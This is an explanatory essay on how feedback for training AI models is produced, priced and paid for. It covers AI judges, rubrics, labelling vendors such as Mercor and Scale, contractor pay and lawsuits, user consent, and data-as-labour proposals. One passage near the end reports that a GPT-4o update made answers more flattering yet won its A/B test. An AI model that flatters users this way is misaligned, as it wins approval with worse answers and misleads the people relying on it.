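A separate AI judge isn't necessarily independent of the model it judges, because the two can share gaps in their knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often miss repairs to an answer. A judge from another company might help, but a developer would have to compare the models' errors to find out.

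### Does the judge know what people want?

An AI judge can learn many general preferences from its training, such as that apologies should sound sincere and summaries shouldn't invent facts. But somebody has to provide details like how a particular shop's refunds take ten working days.

One solution is to write the preferences down. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of general principles and a language model uses them to produce training data. A rubric is usually more specific and lists what a grader should look for and how much each point counts. If the worker adds "refunds take ten working days" to a rubric, an AI judge can check thousands of emails against it. The judge then replaces thousands of human labels but still depends on a person for the knowledge.

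Written criteria seem to help less with matters of judgement. When Lee and colleagues gave their AI judge detailed instructions, its agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. In the 2026 study of stories and research plans, a strong model wrote rubrics based on the expert's comments. Training with these rubrics recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-8B, up from 8%. For Haiku 4.5, it recovered about 35%, slightly less than training without a rubric. Revising the rubrics during training added little for either model.

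When a program can check the result, the developer doesn't need a judge for that part of the work. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI produced its reasoning model o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and this training helped most on tasks with checkable answers. But someone has to build the tasks and the checks. SemiAnalysis says a copy of a website for AI agents to practise on costs about $20,000. The developer pays this once, so if the copy supports a million attempts, each costs two cents.

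Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for RL tasks. It estimates that 64 attempts at one task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. Using the task five times costs $2,400, so a badly made task wastes far more than its price. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, and a developer running its own model may pay much less than $15 per million tokens. Even so, developers still have to pay for human work when checks are automatic. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year.

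### Sending some cases to people

A developer doesn't have to choose one source for every label. Suppose the AI judge is right 70% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it is least confident. It must then be right 73.75% of the time on the rest. If people with 75% accuracy label the uncertain fifth, overall accuracy becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.7375 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.74$$

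At 2023 prices, this costs $0.06 for every pair plus $0.67 for the one in five sent to people, or about $0.19 per pair on average. It is almost as accurate as sending every pair to people at $0.67 each. Sending a random fifth to people instead would raise accuracy only to 71%.

The gain depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, so the developer still needs to check a random sample of the judge's confident answers, as with the shop's unreviewed emails.

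Simply pooling human and AI data has worked less well. Lee and colleagues found no improvement from adding AI labels to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and AI-made examples, and in almost every case the mixture did worse than the better source alone. Even with 95% of the money spent on human examples, the AI-made examples for helpfulness outnumbered them by almost seven to one. Neither group directed people to the cases where the AI was weakest, so these results aren't evidence against doing that.

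The study of stories and research plans tested whether choosing which answers the expert grades produces a better grader. One method selected the answers on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and the other selected those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither produced a better grader than random selection. The second also required the expert to grade every candidate answer first, which would remove most of the saving.

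### Teaching the judge with expert comments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* got much better results by training the grader. The expert wrote comments and scores for answers from the original model, and the team fine-tuned the grader to reproduce them. The team then trained the policy against this grader, updating the grader every few hundred steps with comments on the policy's latest answers.

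This recovered all of the possible improvement for Qwen3-8B with 3 times fewer expert judgements than grading every answer would require, and for Haiku 4.5 with 10 times fewer. With up to 20 times fewer, Qwen3-8B still recovered about 80%. Graders trained on scores alone soon failed, but when the grader learned from the comments without seeing any scores, Qwen3-8B again recovered about 80%. Experts might therefore not need to agree on what a score of 70 means.

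The "expert" in these experiments was Claude Opus, a stronger AI model standing in for a person. Human experts may disagree more, get tired or write shorter comments. The experiments also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, so the exact savings are uncertain.

The method would still be expensive if people gave the feedback. The paper's figures imply that grading every answer for Qwen3-8B took about 150,000 expert judgements. A third of those, 50,000, would cost $5 million at Zhu and Kang's assumed price of $100 each. The cheapest version, with about 7,500 judgements, would cost $750,000. A developer might reasonably accept 80% of the improvement to save more than $4 million, especially if its experts don't have time to write 50,000 comments.

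## Who is paid for feedback and who profits from it

A developer that wants thousands of expert comments usually pays a vendor, a company that finds the experts, gives them tasks, checks their work and sells the results. The vendor keeps part of the money. Users get none of it, although their corrections may be just as useful.

### The market for expert feedback

Vendors built their businesses on microtasks, small judgements that take seconds or minutes and need no special training. Developers still buy these, but they now also pay lawyers, doctors and engineers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese translation of an American magazine story, gives one explanation. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. There is no such test for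 a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026. An advertised rate isn't typical pay, and it doesn't show how many hours a lawyer would get. Many contributors are not specialists. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive of the vendor Scale AI, said that about 60% of its contributors had at least a bachelor's degree and 15% had a PhD (TBPN Digest, 2025). If so, about 40% of a workforce of hundreds of thousands had no bachelor's degree.

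Scale was for years the best-known vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. This made Scale a risky supplier for Meta's competitors, because they would be showing their training data to a company that a rival nearly half owned. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Its chief executive, Jason Droege, said it had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. Droege then moved investment from labelling to building AI applications for large companies and public bodies, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

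Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, grew without outside investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Chen still owns 75% of it, Moreau (2026) reports in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. Snorkel AI, a smaller vendor, used to sell software and now sells finished datasets, to which Reuters attributes its recent growth in *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

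Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. The research firm Sacra estimates Mercor's current sales, and The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* takes its figures from financial documents.

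| Vendor | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, at the rate of October 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion a year, by mid-2025 | SiliconANGLE, in its account of a Reuters story that relied on unnamed people |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion, 2025 | Moreau |
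| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion, 2025 | The company, to Forbes |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year, at the rate of September 2026 | The company, to Reuters |

These figures don't give a reliable ranking. Mercor's are gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors. Scale's include its newer business in applications. A yearly rate scales up sales from a recent month or quarter and assumes they will continue at that level, but in this market one customer can cancel a large project in a day.

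### Where Mercor's revenue goes

Mercor's $614 million was 70% more than its revenue for all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the $614 million, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main customers, based on what Mercor told potential investors. Hornstein points out in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor is at risk if one of them switches to a rival.

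Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The summary makes at least one mistake, describing the 70% increase as year-over-year. But the two-thirds figure is consistent with the 33% gross margin it gives for the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which for Mercor are mostly payments to contractors.

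On these figures, contractors received about $409 million in six months and Mercor kept about $205 million. Mercor pays for its staff and computing out of its share, so not all of it is profit. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries.

A contractor's average pay is harder to work out, because Mercor gives very different figures for the size of its workforce. 凤凰网 reports Mercor's claim that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that held throughout the half-year, the $409 million came to an average of about $525 a week each. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". If five million people had shared the same sum, each would have received $82 in six months, so most of the network probably does little or no work at any given time.

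The founders' gains come mainly from the value of their shares. Forbes estimates that each of the three owns 21% of Mercor, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). The $4.2 billion is 21% of a valuation based on what investors agreed to pay for a small part of the company, so it isn't cash, and it would fall if the large customers left. Contractors are paid by the hour and own nothing that rises in value if their work turns out to be important.

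Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. A 56% margin would leave contractors at most 44% of revenue. Mercor's margin could rise without lower hourly pay, since the company also plans to sell more testing and training services to ordinary companies. A vendor can also raise its margin by selling the same work more than once. Suppose experts earn $100,000 for a dataset that the vendor sells for $150,000. They receive two thirds of the revenue from the first sale, but only 22% of the total if two more customers buy the dataset at the same price.

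Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, argues that selling data instead of hours lets his company pay experts more while keeping its margins. Experts' hourly rates may well be higher under this model, but their income no longer grows with the number of buyers unless their contracts include a royalty.

### Pay and conditions

The experience of a Mercor contractor whom 凤凰网 calls Katya shows why an hourly rate can mislead. After losing content marketing work to AI, she saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI system interviewed her, and she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer before she could start.

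She joined several hundred people writing sample requests, ideal answers and criteria for judging them. Each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. She liked the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When the next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

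This is one person's account, but others describe similar treatment. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors on a Mercor project called Musen, who analysed videos for platforms such as Instagram, had expected work until December. The project ended early, and Mercor offered a new one at a lower rate. The website AI Productivity, which is very critical of Mercor, says roughly 5,000 people worked on Musen. It also quotes Mercor as explaining that the new project had "steadier task volumes" and allowed more hours a week. More hours could make up for a lower rate, but only for people who have the time and get the work.

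Several lawsuits allege that such workers should be classified as employees. California entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and repayment of expenses. Clarkson Law Firm sued Scale on these grounds in December 2024 and Surge in May 2025. The firm represents the workers, so its account of the cases gives only their side. Mercor faces a similar claim in Texas, *White v. Mercor.io*, filed in May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company has asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. Another suit, from July 2026, concerns thousands of college students and others who trained AI models, and alleges that the company controlled their assignments, pay and methods. If the companies lose, feedback will probably cost more, because they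 would add the extra wages and benefits to the price.

A data breach at Mercor led to at least seven further class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws. Meta paused its work with the company. If the interview allegation is correct, applicants who were never hired supplied training data without pay.

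Low-paid raters have some of the same problems and much less money. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

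About two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

The working conditions reported in the survey may also affect the quality of the feedback. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Wen and colleagues found that raters with limited time accepted many wrong answers that looked convincing, so a developer that saves money by cutting time and training may get worse labels. Workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer a union's survey, and 160 people can't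 represent the whole workforce. The figures are therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

Pay outside the United States can be far lower. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling harmful text in Kenya, and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The workers therefore received at most 16% of the contract rate, compared with about two thirds at Mercor. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, supervisors and quality checks. These figures are for labelling done in 2021 and 2022 for a safety filter, so they don't show what raters in Kenya earn now for comparing answers.

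The lawyer's $400 is almost 27 times the $15 that the surveyed workers typically earned. Wages like these depend mainly on what people could earn elsewhere and how many others could do the job. They don't measure how much each person's feedback improves the model, which neither the vendor nor the worker usually knows.

### Experts who train their replacements

Katie Williams, a video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Futurism. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of data workers, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% to replace their own.

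The argument is strongest for knowledge that an expert can write down once. Once a lawyer has listed what a good contract review must include, a developer can reuse her list on millions of answers without paying her again. According to a passage quoted by Longreads, each job of this kind will last only until machines can imitate it, and people will eventually run out of skills to sell.

Vendors expect the opposite. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because each company has its own systems, policies and standards. Ratner expects all useful training data to include some human input for the foreseeable future. Both men sell human expertise, so they benefit if customers and investors believe them. Mercor has also protected itself in case demand for human expertise falls, by buying Deeptune, which builds simulated software in which AI agents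 can practise with less human judgement.

Some knowledge needs constant updating. If the shop changes its refund deadline from ten working days to seven, a model trained on the old rule will be wrong until somebody supplies the new one. But general demand for human knowledge doesn't guarantee work for a particular expert. The finance office can supply the new deadline in one sentence, and a copywriter whose standards a model has already learned may have nothing comparable to add.

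An expert who foresees the harm may still have good reason to take the job. Suppose a developer pays 100 lawyers $4,000 each for ten hours of work, and the resulting model reduces the income of 100,000 lawyers, including those 100, by $100 each. Each lawyer who took part is $3,900 better off, but the profession receives $400,000 and loses $10 million. If one lawyer refuses, the developer hires someone else, and the lawyer who refused still loses $100 without earning the $4,000. Only an agreement among many lawyers could change the outcome.

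Society loses less than the profession does, because clients may pay less for legal help and some people who couldn't afford advice before may now get it. So the objection is mainly about how the gains and losses are distributed. The hourly fee pays experts for their time, but it doesn't compensate their colleagues or give the experts a share of the savings their knowledge makes possible.

### What users agree to

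Most users are in a weaker position than contractors because they may not know they are supplying training data. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, but it excluded business customers' data by default. Its help pages also warned that rating an answer might let the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out, though a person who taps thumbs-down probably means to complain only about that answer.

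In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms and asked people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their new and resumed chats. The switch in the notice was already set to yes. If users agreed, the company could keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change didn't apply to business accounts or to companies that use Claude through its API. Developers often revise such terms, so users have to check the product's settings to see what currently applies.

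A consent switch that is on by default produces more data than one that users must turn on themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to agree. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people. If the shop worker pastes in a customer's complaint, the text may contain the customer's name, address and order, even though the customer never agreed to share them. Developers can filter out personal details, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, though a filter may miss some.

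The usual terms also affect what a model can learn. If the shop has a business account, the correction "ten working days" normally stays out of general training. That protects both the shop and other shops with different deadlines. But it also means that much of the free feedback can come from personal accounts, whose users may be less careful or less expert.

### Does feedback protect the market leader?

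A company that gets useful feedback for free may gain more than it saves in wages. A common argument is that the leading product has the most users, collects the most feedback, improves fastest and so attracts even more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this kind of improvement data-enabled learning. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), they show that the leader's advantage depends on how quickly each company learns, how much data it already has, and which company customers expect to succeed.

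They also distinguish learning across users from learning within users. If the assistant learns from one shop how to write a clearer apology, every shop benefits, but learning that shop's refund deadline helps only that shop. Learning across users can attract new customers, while learning within users mainly makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a rival's product would have to learn the same details again.

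Suppose 1% more users produce $a$% more feedback, 1% more feedback improves quality relative to rivals by $b$%, and 1% better relative quality attracts $c$% more users. An initial lead of $L$ then grows to about

$$\frac{L}{1-abc}$$

as long as $abc$ is less than 1. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.05$ and $c = 2$, a 10% lead in users grows to only about 11%. If $b$ were 0.25, the lead would double to 20%. The leader pulls away without limit only if $abc$ reaches 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that one weak link is enough to keep the whole effect small.

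More users generally produce more feedback. Scale matters most for rare signals such as the hearts at Meta, which a new company might need years to collect in useful numbers. But feedback may not grow in proportion to use, because business accounts are often excluded, some people opt out, and users check less carefully as a model gets better.

It is much less certain that another piece of feedback still helps, because each one adds less as the developer collects more. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of their comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that continued, a company with 32 million comparisons would be 5.5 points ahead of one with one million. If both then collected another 32 million, the gap would shrink to about one point. This extrapolates far beyond the study's roughly 65,000 comparisons, but any curve that flattens in this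 way favours the company that is catching up.

Old feedback also loses value. In Meta's test on its character chatbots, recent conversations made better training material than earlier ones. A newcomer may therefore not need to match all the feedback the leader has collected, but it does need current users, and the leader still has more of them.

Better feedback doesn't always produce a better product. At Airbnb, a larger model without the feedback scored slightly higher for helpfulness than a smaller model with it. A competitor with a larger model and no feedback could have matched the improved system on that measure, at a higher running cost. Users may also prefer a product for reasons unrelated to quality. The GPT-4o update that made answers more flattering did well in its A/B test, so feedback can attract users while making the answers worse.

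The argument is weakest in its claim that rivals can't get the same signal. Mercor sells to the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to newer companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. It is planning an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to two unnamed people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These customers don't necessarily receive the same data, but they can hire people with the same knowledge. They can also use AI feedback, or train on the answers of a stronger model that already reflects what its users taught it.

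Some signals are harder to buy. Cursor sees which of its own model's edits programmers keep, and a panel of hired experts can't easily imitate thousands of programmers working on private projects. A competing code editor can collect the same kind of signal only if it has its own users. Customer-specific knowledge is even harder to replace, but the customer has some power here. A shop, for example, can give its refund rules to another company whenever it likes, though it can't as easily move the many small preferences that an assistant has inferred from its workers' edits.

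On this evidence, feedback alone probably doesn't give the largest general chatbot a lasting lead. It is more likely to protect a specialised product that people use constantly, where tasks keep changing and only the provider can see the results. A/B tests at Cursor, GitHub and Meta show that feedback can improve a product's own scores, but no one has measured whether that improvement increases market share and so brings in more feedback.

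### The case for treating data as labour

Perhaps people should be paid for feedback that earns money for a company. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues made this argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), before chat assistants were common. They wrote that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that a company may collect and own, and proposed treating it as labour, which belongs to the people who produce it.

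The paper's case for paying people for their data is partly about fairness. If AI reduces the income people earn from ordinary work, these payments would give them a share in what replaces it. Payment could also improve the quality of the data, because people who receive nothing for it have little reason to make it accurate or complete. The shop worker might explain when the ten-day deadline applies if somebody paid her for the extra minute. The third concern is the power of a few large platforms, which collect most of the data and have little reason to pay for something they get free. The paper suggests that competition, unions of data workers and government could each put pressure on them.

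Payments to users for their feedback may be too small to matter. *Time* estimated that a leading company spends about $1 billion a year on human data. If a developer spent that much on users' feedback and divided it equally among 500 million users, each would get $2 a year. People with valuable knowledge could get more if the company paid only for useful corrections, but it would have to work out which corrections were useful.

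Companies can also reply that users are already paid with a free or cheap service. This is a reasonable answer for someone who uses a free chatbot, but it is less convincing for a subscriber who pays every month and also supplies feedback. Users also get the same service whether they correct it every day or never, so this form of payment gives them no reason to write better corrections.

Paying for corrections could also make them less reliable. The shop worker corrects the deadline because she needs a correct email. If she earned ten cents per correction, she would have a reason to change sentences that were fine, and somebody with a chatbot could produce thousands of false corrections overnight. The developer would then also have to pay for test questions and repeated labels. Payment might also push people who are short of money to give up private information that wealthier people can afford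 to keep.

Paid raters suit work that nobody would do for its own sake, such as writing careful criteria, and developers already pay for that. Unpaid users are useful partly because they aren't trying to produce data, so sharing the gains is a stronger reason to pay them than getting better feedback. This favours payments that don't depend on the number of corrections, such as a lower subscription price for people who allow training, or a collective fund.

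### Dividing the value fairly

Suppose a developer wants to pay people according to what their feedback added. Users A and B each report that refunds take ten working days, and user C reports that the shop's return address has changed. The refund correction improves the model by 4 points whether one or both users report it. The address correction adds 2 points, so the total improvement is 6 points.

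An obvious method is to remove one person's feedback at a time and measure how much worse the model gets. By this measure, A's feedback is worth nothing because the developer still has the deadline from B, and B's is worth nothing for the same reason. Removing C's feedback makes the model 2 points worse. C is therefore credited with 2 of the 6 points, and no one gets credit for the more valuable correction.

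The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit by considering every order in which the contributors could have arrived. For each order, it credits each person with the improvement they add when they arrive. Their share is the average of those credits over all orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
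| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each person receives 2, and the shares add up to the full 6 points. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, the share of person $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

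where $v(S)$ is the improvement from the feedback of group $S$ alone, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before $i$.

The example also shows why individual users have so little bargaining power. The developer loses nothing if only A or only B withdraws a correction, but it loses 4 points if both do. This is the practical argument for a union of data workers. Removing one person at a time measures her leverage if she threatens to leave, while the Shapley value is a proposal for what she ought to receive.

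C's correction is worth half as much as A's, but she receives the same amount because nobody else made that correction. If ten people had reported the deadline, each would have received only 0.4. That seems hard on the tenth person, who knew as much as the first, but it is difficult to avoid if the payments can't exceed the total.

The rule is also easy to cheat. If A opens a second account and sends the same correction again, it appears to come from three people, and each account gets about 1.33 points. A then has about 2.67 points and B has about 1.33. To prevent this, a company would have to verify who its users are, which makes the privacy problem worse. Paying only the first person to report a mistake would remove the reason to send copies, but it would reward speed over care and leave B with nothing.

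The values are also hard to measure. Twenty contributors can form over a million possible groups, and in principle the developer would have to train and test a model for each. Researchers instead estimate the average from a random sample of orders, which is practical for small models but very expensive for large ones. The result also depends on the test. If none of the developer's test questions is about refunds, A and B earn nothing, however many customers their correction helps.
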